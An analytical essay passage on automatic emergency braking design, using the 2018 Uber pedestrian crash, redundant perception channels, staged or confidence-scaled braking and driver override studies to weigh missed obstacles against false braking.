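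Together, the two rules meant that the car would almost never brake hard for a real obstacle. At 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, a car needs a deceleration of 7 m/s² to stop for a stationary obstacle 26 metres ahead. After a second without braking, the obstacle is 7 metres ahead and the car needs more than 25 m/s², nearly three times what its tyres can deliver. Slightly harder braking could have prevented the collision before the delay, but no braking could prevent it afterwards, and the further rule then stopped the car from braking hard. The car would still brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, for example because a vehicle ahead had sped up.

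Uber had some reason to fear needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. It accepts that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in a developmental system, where designers expect errors. It objects that Uber combined the delay with a policy of not braking for crashes the vehicle could no longer avoid, and had also removed other safeguards.

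### The crash second by second

The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The street lights were on and the road was dry. The vehicle's records show how the system classified her and what path it predicted she would take.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
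| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
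| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The car covered about 19 metres during the second in which the system suppressed braking. It slowed slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction. It hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

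#### Where the time went

The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency. The software kept tracking her until the crash. The record describes a failure to predict her path, although *Perception Simplex* summarises it as the system ignoring her existence.

Two design choices caused it. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, many of them standing still. The software also did not include crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could infer a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it continued to classify the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. It treated unknown objects as obstacles only if they were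 directly in the car's path.

If the software had predicted her path 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away, steady braking at about 2.7 m/s² would have stopped it in time. That is far below the threshold for an emergency, so action suppression would never have started.

The suppression's effect depends on what else the system was allowed to do. When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The speeds below are rough calculations for a car that starts braking at that moment.

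| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching the point of impact |
|---|---|
| None beyond the planned slowing, as happened | 63 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | 56 km/h |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ (with Uber's later jerk limit) | 37 km/h |
| Up to 9 m/s², with the brake delay and build-up used by Esquer and colleagues | 28 km/h |

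Removing the suppression would have reduced the impact speed only if Uber had also allowed braking that could not prevent the crash. Even then, with Uber's other limits unchanged, the reduction would have been only about 7 km/h. Under the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. The suppression, the jerk limit and the rule against braking only to soften a crash each worsened the effects of the others. Braking would also have given the pedestrian slightly more time to walk clear of the car.

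#### The operator

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. She was streaming a television show on it, and she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators.

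The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help. Sounding it when suppression began would have given the operator one more second, but an operator who takes a second to react would still have hit the pedestrian with almost no braking. To avoid the collision, the operator would have had to brake fully about two seconds before impact, when the system still predicted that the pedestrian, whom it had classified as a cyclist, would stay in the next lane.

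Uber's delay relied on the operator, but the company had done little to help her stay alert. She had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. On the crash trip, she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds. Uber had a camera pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second person in the car. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting an automated system's failures when it seldom fails.

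### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was driving because Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, not because of false braking. The companies' reasons were that the radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module could not prioritize commands if both systems sent them.

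Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded. It created 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle, based on video of the crash. In the simulation the system recognised her as a hazard at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no reaction from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The car could avoid her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path.

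However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it did not address what to do when the sensors may be wrong, which is the problem Uber's delay was meant to solve. It also assumed that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo had an interest in the outcome.

Physical tests make it likely that the standard car would have prevented the death or at least hit the pedestrian much more slowly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Euro NCAP found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), a little slower than the Uber vehicle was going. These tests did not measure how often the standard car would have braked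 falsely on the same streets.

#### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's warning and emergency braking on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. Its software now kept an object's history when the classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber first shortened the period during which the software suppressed braking, then removed it. It also let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³.

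Uber ran sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Because of the better prediction, the car did not need emergency braking in the simulation.

The company also reported no increase in false alarms or needless hard braking after it removed the suppression. This is encouraging, but the new tests took place on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² must start about 0.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, compared with 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. The system could therefore track a doubtful object for longer before it had to brake. The system had also improved in other ways, so the result does not show that the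 old software would have worked well without the suppression.

### Waiting when detections come and go

A fixed wait can also become longer if the software loses the object and starts the wait again. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, the late braking and the collisions happened because the controller treated a returning vehicle as new, much as Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's history. The average delay was 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 17 metres.

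The study also tested the opposite error. Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in 72.6% of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Because most phantoms were so brief, requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. But the paper gives no collision rate for this rule on its own. If the system detects a real vehicle only intermittently, each gap resets the count, so the rule could add to the delay that caused the collisions.

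Another safeguard slowed the car whenever perception became unstable. It cut the collision rate in the highway runs from 27.3% to 9.4% and lengthened travel times by 6.8%. With all the safeguards active, including a limit on abrupt changes in braking, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9% and false emergency braking by 54.1%.

These percentages may not apply to real cars because the researchers inserted the errors directly into the perception software's output and used deliberately simple controllers. Their baseline figures also seem inconsistent. Emergency braking occurred in 6.1% of the runs without errors, although it required a time to collision below 1.2 seconds and the lowest value observed was 1.6 seconds.

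Software can reduce the delay by predicting an object's position for a short time after the sensors lose it. The car can then brake for a real object without restarting its count. This also prolongs false detections, so designers have to limit how long the prediction continues.

### A second channel with a deadline

A system can delay braking and still avoid a real obstacle if it brakes by the last point at which braking can prevent a collision. It can therefore set a deadline for its checks instead of a fixed duration, which gives it more time when it detects the object early. Uber's system instead suppressed braking for a full second, starting only when the braking it was permitted to use could no longer prevent a collision.

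Designers still have to choose what the system does if the doubt remains at the deadline. One option is to base the braking decision on a second perception channel that is simpler than the main one, independent of it, and fast enough to meet the deadline. This channel provides stronger evidence against an obstacle if it can show that the space is empty than if it merely fails to find an object. For example, a laser scanner that measures the road surface behind the supposed obstacle provides good evidence that nothing is blocking its beam, while a camera program that finds no match for any class it can recognize provides much weaker evidence that the space is empty.

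#### Stopping when the channels disagree

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for automated vehicles. Several AI models process data from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A monitor compares the objects they report within a zone around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. A disagreement about an object outside the zone has no effect, but if the object enters the zone and the models still disagree by more than set limits, the monitor raises an alarm.

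The researchers tested this in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3 and a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model recorded a few points and recognised no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the car made an emergency stop. The design requires a majority of the models to confirm an object, but the test used only two, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

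A second monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. It flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the software with the recorded data, the software recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. SMIRK responds to the same kind of alarm by withholding braking.

In an unfamiliar scene, the full design would switch to a channel without AI, which groups lidar points and compares their shapes with simple forms, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated this switch. They tested the design qualitatively and did not count false stops or missed obstacles. The design stops the car at every unresolved disagreement, which limits how long the car can withhold braking for a real object that at least one model reports. It prevents false braking only when the models come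 to agree before the supposed object enters the zone.

#### A channel with known limits

*Perception Simplex* adds a simpler channel mainly to catch obstacles that the AI software misses. The channel groups lidar points by their geometry, without identifying the objects they belong to. Bansal and colleagues argue that detecting which space is occupied is enough to avoid a collision, although identifying what occupies it helps with prediction and smoother driving.

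The advantage of this simple method is that its limits can be calculated. The lower an obstacle is, the closer it must be before enough laser beams hit it. With the lidar settings of the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recordings from Waymo's automated vehicles, the calculated minimum height stayed below half a metre at all distances up to 75 metres. From the range at which detection is certain, the researchers derive a maximum safe speed:

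v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration, L is the longest computing delay, and D is the distance available for stopping after subtracting a safety margin. For example, with 70 metres available, a delay of half a second and braking at 8.8 m/s², the car can travel at up to about 111 km/h. If a wet road limits braking to 5 m/s², the maximum drops to about 87 km/h.

The researchers tested the method on 16 scenes with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a possible collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of them to the channel's detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the channel had detected those too. Most had failed to match because the labelled boxes were larger than the real objects. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames and all the scenes were in clear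 weather.

The guarantee is also limited to stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian walking into the car's path. The analysis leaves out the parts of the algorithm that reduce false positives. If the simple channel detects an obstacle that does not exist, the car brakes even when the AI software detects nothing there. The design therefore protects against missed obstacles at the risk of more false braking.

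It might not have helped in Tempe either. The simple channel intervenes only if the main software has failed to detect an object, and Uber's software had detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted where she would go.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a later design by some of the same researchers, makes the response less drastic. They acknowledge that the earlier version can only order a full stop and can greatly reduce performance even when the AI software is working correctly. In the new design, the safety channel first sends the main software the limits its plan violates and requests another plan. The safety channel takes over only if the new plan violates them too. The car might then change lanes or slow down earlier instead of stopping, even if the safety channel is wrong about the obstacle.

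#### When both channels share a cause of error

A second channel helps much less if the same cause can produce errors in both. If each channel misses 1% of real obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases. If a tenth of each channel's misses come from a shared cause, the figure rises to about 0.11%. A shared cause can also produce the same false detection in both channels, and their agreement then raises the system's confidence in an obstacle that does not exist.

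Two channels that use different algorithms can still fail from the same cause. The fallback channel in *Connected Dependability Cage* does not use AI, but it relies on lidar, as does one of the AI models it is meant to replace, so a faulty scanner could affect both. *Synergistic Simplex* calls two functions independent if neither depends on the other's output, even when they use the same sensor data. This definition rules out errors spreading from one function to the other, but not bad sensor data causing errors in both.

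The shared error can also come after detection. Uber's vehicle had lidar, radar and cameras, but their data all went to the same path-prediction software, so adding sensors would not have corrected the software's assumption about where the pedestrian was heading. Volvo's emergency brake was closer to an independent channel because it had its own sensors and its own logic for when to brake. But it used the same brake module and radar frequencies as Uber's system, which is why the companies had switched it off.

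## Braking gently while the system checks

If a system waits for more evidence before braking, the car keeps approaching the obstacle without slowing down. Braking gently during the wait lets the car get closer before it has to brake hard, which gives the system longer to check. If the system still decides too late, the car has at least lost some speed. But the driver and anyone behind will notice the braking for false detections that the system could otherwise have dismissed without affecting them.

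### From primed brakes to full force

The mildest response is to move the brake pads up to the discs without slowing the car, so that braking force builds up sooner when the driver or the software brakes. The 2005 Mercedes-Benz S-Class warned its driver and primed the brakes in this way but left the braking to the driver, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking*. In the brake profile that Esquer and colleagues used, force starts to build 0.065 seconds after the command. If priming removed that delay entirely, a car at 50 km/h would stop 0.9 metres shorter, and a false detection would have no effect that the driver could notice.

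A brake pulse is the next step up. In *The automatic emergency braking protects against rear-end collisions*, Bosch describes a short but noticeable jerk that comes after the warning and before longer braking. A pulse of 0.3 g lasting 0.3 seconds slows the car by only 3 km/h, so its main use is to make the driver look up.

Partial braking slows the car noticeably. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 2006 with PRE-SAFE Brake, according to the company's own account in *Active Brake Assist*. FenderBender's *Mercedes Autonomous Braking Can Reduce Crash Severity* reported that the car braked at up to 0.4 g, or around 40% of its maximum, from about 1.6 seconds before the calculated impact. A later version added full braking. According to the motoring site Auto123, it gave a warning 2.6 seconds before impact, braked partially at 1.6 seconds and braked fully at 0.6 seconds. Betschinske and Peters took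 the two braking thresholds for their simplified system from this design.

The system moves through these stages because time is running out and the driver hasn't acted, not because it doubts the obstacle exists. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz PRE-SAFE® Brake* (2010) describes full braking as a last step, taken when the system determines that the car can no longer avoid the collision. A Mercedes-Benz Canada manager explained the late timing to Auto123 by citing research in which drivers who felt full braking earlier jerked the steering wheel or did something else that made the collision worse. Braking in stages still helps with doubtful detections, because the sensors deliver more frames during partial braking.

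Fixed thresholds of this kind work much better at low speeds. Suppose a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a dry road starts braking at 0.4 g when the time to collision is 1.6 seconds, and increases to 0.9 g when it falls to 0.6 seconds. Assume also that the brakes act instantly. A car travelling at 50 km/h stops more than a metre short of the obstacle. A car travelling at 100 km/h hits it at about 61 km/h, although full braking from the first threshold would have stopped the car just in time.

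Some systems can therefore skip the mild stages. According to a later Mercedes-Benz manual, the car can brake and warn the driver at the same time in especially critical situations. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System* describes the same exception for hazards that appear too suddenly for a warning.

### A stationary obstacle at 50 km/h

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when its sensors first report a stationary obstacle 1.6 seconds, or 22.2 metres, ahead. The road is dry and the brakes reach their full 0.9 g instantly. If the car keeps its speed while the system checks, full braking must begin within about 0.8 seconds.

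If the car instead brakes gently at b for a time t, and then fully at a, it needs a total distance of

v·t − ½·b·t² + (v − b·t)² / (2a)

The first two terms are the distance covered during gentle braking, and the last is the distance needed to stop from the remaining speed. Setting the total to 22.2 metres gives the longest time the system can spend checking.

| Braking during the check | Time to decide | Speed lost if the system uses all of it |
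|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 s | 0 km/h |
| 0.2 g | 1.1 s | 8 km/h |
| 0.3 g | 1.4 s | 15 km/h |
| 0.4 g | 2.1 s | 29 km/h |

Braking at 0.3 g gives the system another 0.6 seconds, or six more frames at ten frames per second. The car is then travelling at 35 km/h with 5.3 metres left. If the system dismisses the detection as false only at that point, the car has slowed by about 15 km/h unnecessarily, and by less if the system dismisses it earlier.

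Designers can also cap how much speed the car loses before the system decides. With a cap of 10 km/h, the car brakes at 0.3 g for 0.9 seconds and then holds its new speed. The system still has about 1.25 seconds to decide, so the cap reduces the lost speed by a third and shortens the checking time by less than 0.2 seconds.

Real brakes shorten all these times. With the delay and rate of build-up that Esquer and colleagues used, the system has about 0.6 seconds to check if the car keeps its speed and 1.1 seconds if it brakes at 0.3 g. Gentle braking adds almost the same amount of time as before, partly because the brakes are already lightly applied when the system commands full force. On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the times with ideal brakes fall to 0.2 and 0.5 seconds.

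Gentle braking becomes dangerous when it replaces full braking. If the car starts braking at 0.3 g only 0.8 seconds before impact and never brakes harder, it hits the obstacle at about 41 km/h, with two thirds of its original kinetic energy. Full braking from the same point would have stopped it. Even if gentle braking starts at 1.6 seconds, the car hits at 28 km/h unless the braking force increases. To stop at 0.3 g alone, the car would have to start braking 2.4 seconds before impact.

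The system therefore needs a rule for what to do if it is still unsure at the deadline for full braking. Uber's test vehicle had the wrong rule, which was to slow only gradually once its permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. If failing to brake for a real obstacle does 1,000 times as much harm as braking fully for a false one, the car should brake fully at the deadline even when the detection is very probably false.

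For the same loss of speed, braking hard briefly gains more time than braking gently. If the car in the example braked fully for half a second to lose the same 15 km/h and then held its speed, the system would have about 1.65 seconds to decide instead of 1.4. The case for gentle braking therefore depends on how people react to it.

### Force that rises with confidence

In September 2016, Tesla proposed a different scheme, in which radar could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. According to Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), the cars would first record when they would have braked, without braking, and compare this with what their drivers did. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, the cars would begin "mild braking" for radar objects that the camera did not detect. Braking force would increase with the system's confidence that a collision was coming, reaching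 full strength at about 99.99%. The Register (2016) compared this with how a cautious human drives.

The post also describes a case where early, mild braking could help. An overhead sign on a rise often appears on radar to be on a collision course, and neither navigation data nor satellite positioning is accurate enough to show that the car will pass underneath. By the time the car is close enough for the system to determine this, it is too late to brake. Mild braking would give the system more time to check, but slowing for every such sign would annoy the driver, so Tesla also planned a list of harmless objects.

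Whether force should rise with confidence at all depends on how the harm of false braking grows with force. Let f be the braking force as a share of the maximum. Suppose that a miss causes 1,000 units of harm, that braking prevents harm in proportion to f, and that the harm of false braking grows with the square of f, because hard braking is disproportionately dangerous. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, the average harm is

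1,000 × p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f²

This is smallest when f = 500 × p / (1 − p), capped at 1. The best force therefore rises with p, reaching half strength when p is about 0.1% and full strength when p is about 0.2%. If the harm of false braking were proportional to force, partial braking would never be better than both full braking and no braking.

By this reasoning, Tesla was right to scale the braking force but set the threshold for full force extremely high. The 99.99% is the probability of a collision, not just of an obstacle being there, so it also depends on whether the driver will still steer or brake. This makes the rule even more cautious, because the probability of hitting even a solid obstacle may not get that high until just before impact. Tesla acknowledged that the car might not avoid every collision, but expected it to slow enough that serious injuries to its occupants would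 be unlikely. The post contains no test results to support this.

Any such scheme also needs calibrated confidence scores, or the braking force will not match the evidence. When Tesla later dropped the radar, its head of AI, Andrej Karpathy, cited training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video to explain the decision, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*.

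### Braking earlier so that the car can brake more gently

Most of these schemes still begin about two seconds or less before impact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a system called Automatic Preventive Braking that starts much earlier. It brakes when the gap to the vehicle ahead becomes unsafe, even if both vehicles are travelling at the same speed and no collision is imminent.

The system calculates how far the car would travel if it braked smoothly to a stop, with limits on both its deceleration and its jerk. It subtracts the distance in which the vehicle ahead could stop if it braked as hard as the designers consider reasonable. The result is the safe distance:

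safe distance = (v·T − j·T³/6) + (v − j·T²/2)² / (2a) − v_f² / (2a_f)

Here v is the car's speed, a its deceleration limit, j its jerk limit, and T = a/j the time it takes to reach that deceleration. The vehicle ahead has speed v_f and maximum deceleration a_f. This version applies when the car is not already braking and does not stop before reaching a. Once the gap is too small, the car builds up its braking smoothly until the gap is safe again, the car has stopped, or the driver switches the system off.

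If the car starts at a safe distance and the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than assumed, the car cannot run into it. This mathematical guarantee covers the braking and holds only if the system detects the vehicle ahead.

Smooth braking makes a false activation milder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would therefore let the system brake on weaker evidence and at higher speeds than conventional emergency braking does, so that it misses fewer obstacles. They estimate that it would eliminate about 99% of rear-end crashes using existing sensors. They derived that figure from an assumed failure rate of one in 100 dangerous situations, not from a road trial.

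#### How often such a system would brake

Gentler braking has to start earlier. The following table applies the formula to a car travelling at 100 km/h, assuming that a vehicle ahead could brake at up to 8.8 m/s². The limits in the first column are illustrative.

| Deceleration and jerk limits | Distance at which braking starts for a stationary obstacle | Safe gap behind a vehicle at the same speed |
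|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² and 3 m/s³ | 142 m | 99 m (3.6 s) |
| 5 m/s² and 10 m/s³ | 84 m | 40 m (1.5 s) |
| 8.8 m/s² and 25 m/s³ | 49 m | 5 m (0.2 s) |

With the mildest braking limits, the system has to decide whether to brake for a stationary object from 142 metres away, where the radar may be unable to distinguish a stalled car from a bridge. The system would brake more gently for false detections but would probably make more of them.

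It would also brake for many real vehicles. A driver who follows one second behind at 100 km/h has a gap of 28 metres, too short for either of the first two rows. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to drop back each time. Designers can shorten the safe gap by assuming that the vehicle ahead will brake less hard, but the guarantee then fails if it brakes harder than assumed.

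A milder, earlier braking stage may act about five times as often as full braking. Betschinske and Peters simulated a simplified emergency brake on drone recordings of ordinary traffic, without letting it affect the cars. Of the 250 braking events with complete recordings, 210 were partial and 40 were full. All but one of the partial brakings occurred at intersections and roundabouts, where there was about one every 8 kilometres. The researchers did not design the system for good performance, so a production system should do better.

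If braking gently for a false detection does a fifth of the harm of braking fully but happens five times as often, the total harm is the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect most drivers to accept mild interventions, as they accept electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. But drivers can usually feel the slide that triggers stability control, whereas they have no way to tell why a car is slowing on an empty road because of a false detection.

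Complaints from many Tesla owners suggest that losing this much speed matters, even though NHTSA found no collisions among the reports. The owners typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph, and the low end of that range is about the loss in the 50 km/h example.

Carmakers have had commercial reasons to make their cars brake gently and to make them brake hard. A marketing manager at the supplier Valeo told IEEE Spectrum that the industry was proceeding step by step to win drivers' trust. But the German motoring club ADAC took points off a BMW 5 Series because it braked only partially after warning the driver.

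### How people cope with unexpected braking

#### The driver behind

When a car brakes gently, the driver behind can avoid a collision without using all of their own car's braking capacity. Suppose two cars are travelling one second apart at 100 km/h and the first brakes to a stop. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the first car brakes at 3 m/s², the second can avoid a collision by braking at about 3.4 m/s². If the first car brakes at 8.8 m/s², the second would need to brake at almost 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

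However, a fixed reaction time is a simplification. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) analysed how drivers braked in rear-end situations and found that the timing depended strongly on urgency, measured by how fast the vehicle ahead grew in the driver's view. Drivers typically started to brake less than a second after the urgency reached a certain level. When it was higher, they started sooner and increased their braking faster. A gently braking car grows more slowly in view, so the driver behind may take longer to respond after it starts to brake, but has more time and braking force left.

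Brake lights help because they show that a car is braking before its change of speed becomes obvious. In *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, De Winter, Saffarian and Senders (2022) had people in a driving simulator follow a car at 13.4 or 33.4 metres. The car braked at 1.7 or 6.5 m/s², and the drivers responded later without brake lights. A system that brakes gently should therefore switch on the brake lights from the start, even though this makes some following drivers brake for a false detection.

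Some designs limit braking force for the sake of the traffic behind. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz Collision Prevention Assist* (2011) describes a brake assistant that adds only enough force to stop before the obstacle, if possible, so that the cars behind can stop too. In the 50 km/h example, this rule would mean braking steadily at about 4.3 m/s² from the first detection. However, Collision Prevention Assist calculated this force only after the driver had judged that braking was needed and pressed the pedal.

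#### The driver of the braking car

In principle, the driver can cancel false braking by pressing the accelerator. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator. While the car was steering and controlling its own speed, the emergency brake slowed it at 5 m/s² for no reason, with a truck behind. A warning sounded and appeared on the head-up display as the braking began.

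| What the driver did before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator and cancelled the braking | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the right foot | 9 |

The 16 participants with experience of driver assistance had read an information sheet explaining how to override the braking. Only two of them overrode it, compared with five of the 16 without experience. The difference is too small to show that the sheet did harm, but reading it clearly did not lead drivers to override the braking reliably.

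The seven drivers who cancelled the braking took an average of 0.8 seconds to move their foot and another 1.1 seconds to press the accelerator. Five of them hesitated. In those 1.9 seconds, a car braking at 5 m/s² would lose 34 km/h, and one braking at 0.3 g would lose 20 km/h. These averages come from only seven people, in a simulator where the truck posed no real danger. But the car in the 50 km/h example would have reached its deadline after 1.4 seconds, before the average driver in this group had pressed the accelerator.

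Tesla drivers who complained, by contrast, usually overrode the braking, but they were dealing with cruise control rather than an emergency warning. The simulator study tested only one strength of braking, so it does not show how many more drivers would cancel gentler braking.

The researchers suggest that the seven drivers who pressed the brake did so automatically, out of long practice. A brake pulse meant to get the driver's attention may likewise lead some drivers to brake for a false detection, which makes the slowdown worse for the vehicle behind.

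A press on the accelerator can also be unintentional. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich points out that hard braking pushes the driver's foot further onto the pedal. Software that treats every press as an override could then release the brakes in front of a real obstacle. In the emergency systems the university describes, the accelerator is inactive during braking, and the driver has to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before driving on. This prevents accidental overrides but stops the driver from quickly cancelling false braking.

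### Turning the results into limits

Such results let designers limit what a system may do before it has confirmed a detection. The gap to the car behind shrinks by at most the speed lost multiplied by the following driver's reaction time. If that car follows half a second behind at 100 km/h, the gap is 14 metres. To keep at least 5 metres with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car in front may lose no more than about 21 km/h. It could brake at 0.3 g for 2 seconds or at 0.9 g for 0.7 seconds. The limit must cover duration as well as force, because gentle braking that lasts too long closes the gap just as much.

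For the car's own driver, designers have to test people who do not expect the braking. ISO 26262, the international standard on electronic faults in vehicles, classifies malfunctions partly by the share of people who can control them. If every participant in a test copes, the number needed to demonstrate a given share is

n = log(1 − confidence) / log(required share)

If all 29 participants in a test cope with the braking, designers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of drivers can, but the same confidence for 99% of drivers requires 299 participants who all cope. Even if 99% of drivers can cope, a test with 29 people has about a one in four chance of including someone who cannot. Each combination of braking strength and duration needs its own test, so designers can realistically test only a few.

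In the simulator, 25 of the 32 participants did not cancel the braking, which is evidence against limits that depend on the driver doing so. A safer limit keeps the loss of speed tolerable even if nobody in the car reacts. It should apply only while the system is in doubt, because a limit still in force at the last braking point would cause a collision if the doubtful detection turned out to be a real obstacle.

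## Asking the driver to confirm

The driver can often see at a glance whether the road ahead is empty, and a system that suspects a false detection can try to use that knowledge in three ways. It can warn the driver and leave the braking to them. It can make a confirmation request, which asks the driver whether the obstacle is real. Or it can infer the driver's judgement from their gaze, steering or pedal use.

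### How long people need

A driver who is asked to confirm a detection has to work out which object the question refers to, decide whether it is real and find the right button, in addition to looking up, seeing the hazard and braking as they would after a warning. If the object does not exist, the driver has to search the scene until satisfied that nothing is there, and people are poor at noticing what is missing. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) found that drivers responded quickly to a stop sign, a crossing pedestrian or a braking car ahead, but often did not react when the automation failed at low speed.

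Published reaction times are hard to compare because researchers start the clock at different moments. In one simulator experiment, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) started it when the vehicle ahead began to slow. If the driver swerved, a force of 1.125 pounds (5 newtons) on the steering wheel counted as the response. A time measured this way can include a period before any alarm sounded.

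A driver who is watching can realistically start braking in about one second when the vehicle ahead is visibly getting closer. The seven simulator drivers who cancelled a false emergency braking took 1.9 seconds on average to press the accelerator, although they had a warning and felt the car slow down. Answering an explicit question should take longer. Kuribayashi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Recognition Assistance Interface for Human-Automation Cooperation in Pedestrian Risk Prediction*, allowed six seconds for people who were playing a phone game when the question came.

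The following table shows how far ahead the system must detect a stationary obstacle for the driver to respond before the last braking point. The assumptions are a dry road, braking at 8.8 m/s² and a quarter of a second for the brakes to build up force. The response times are round figures based on the evidence above, except for the three seconds, which is a guess.

| Speed | Warning, driver watching (1 s) | Warning, driver looking away (2 s) | Question, driver watching (3 s) | Question, driver occupied (6 s) |
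|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 14 m | 23 m | 31 m | 56 m |
| 50 km/h | 28 m | 42 m | 56 m | 98 m |
| 80 km/h | 56 m | 78 m | 100 m | 167 m |
| 100 km/h | 79 m | 106 m | 134 m | 217 m |

The car that detects an object 14 metres ahead at 50 km/h has no time to ask the driver to confirm it. If its radar had detected the object at 60 metres, a driver watching the road would have had just enough time to answer, but a driver busy with something else would not. At 100 km/h, the car would have to ask even a driver watching the road 134 metres before the obstacle.

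The warning distances are also optimistic, because drivers seldom brake as hard as an emergency system does. Many warnings also come later than the table requires. If a car at 50 km/h starts emergency braking one second before impact and warns the driver only 0.8 seconds before that, the minimum under the United Nations rule, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond will brake about 0.7 seconds after the system does. The warning prepares the driver, but the system still has to decide by itself whether to act on the doubtful detection.

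Braking gently while the driver thinks does not make the explicit question practical either. At 50 km/h, braking at 0.3 g for the three seconds reduces the required distance from 56 metres to about 31. But by the time the driver answers that nothing is there, the car has slowed to 18 km/h, and most of the false braking that the question was meant to prevent has happened.

### What an answer is worth

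Even if the driver answers in time, a "yes" adds little, because a driver who knows the obstacle is real can press the brake. Only a "no" could justify withholding automatic braking, and its value depends on how often drivers say "no" when the obstacle is real.

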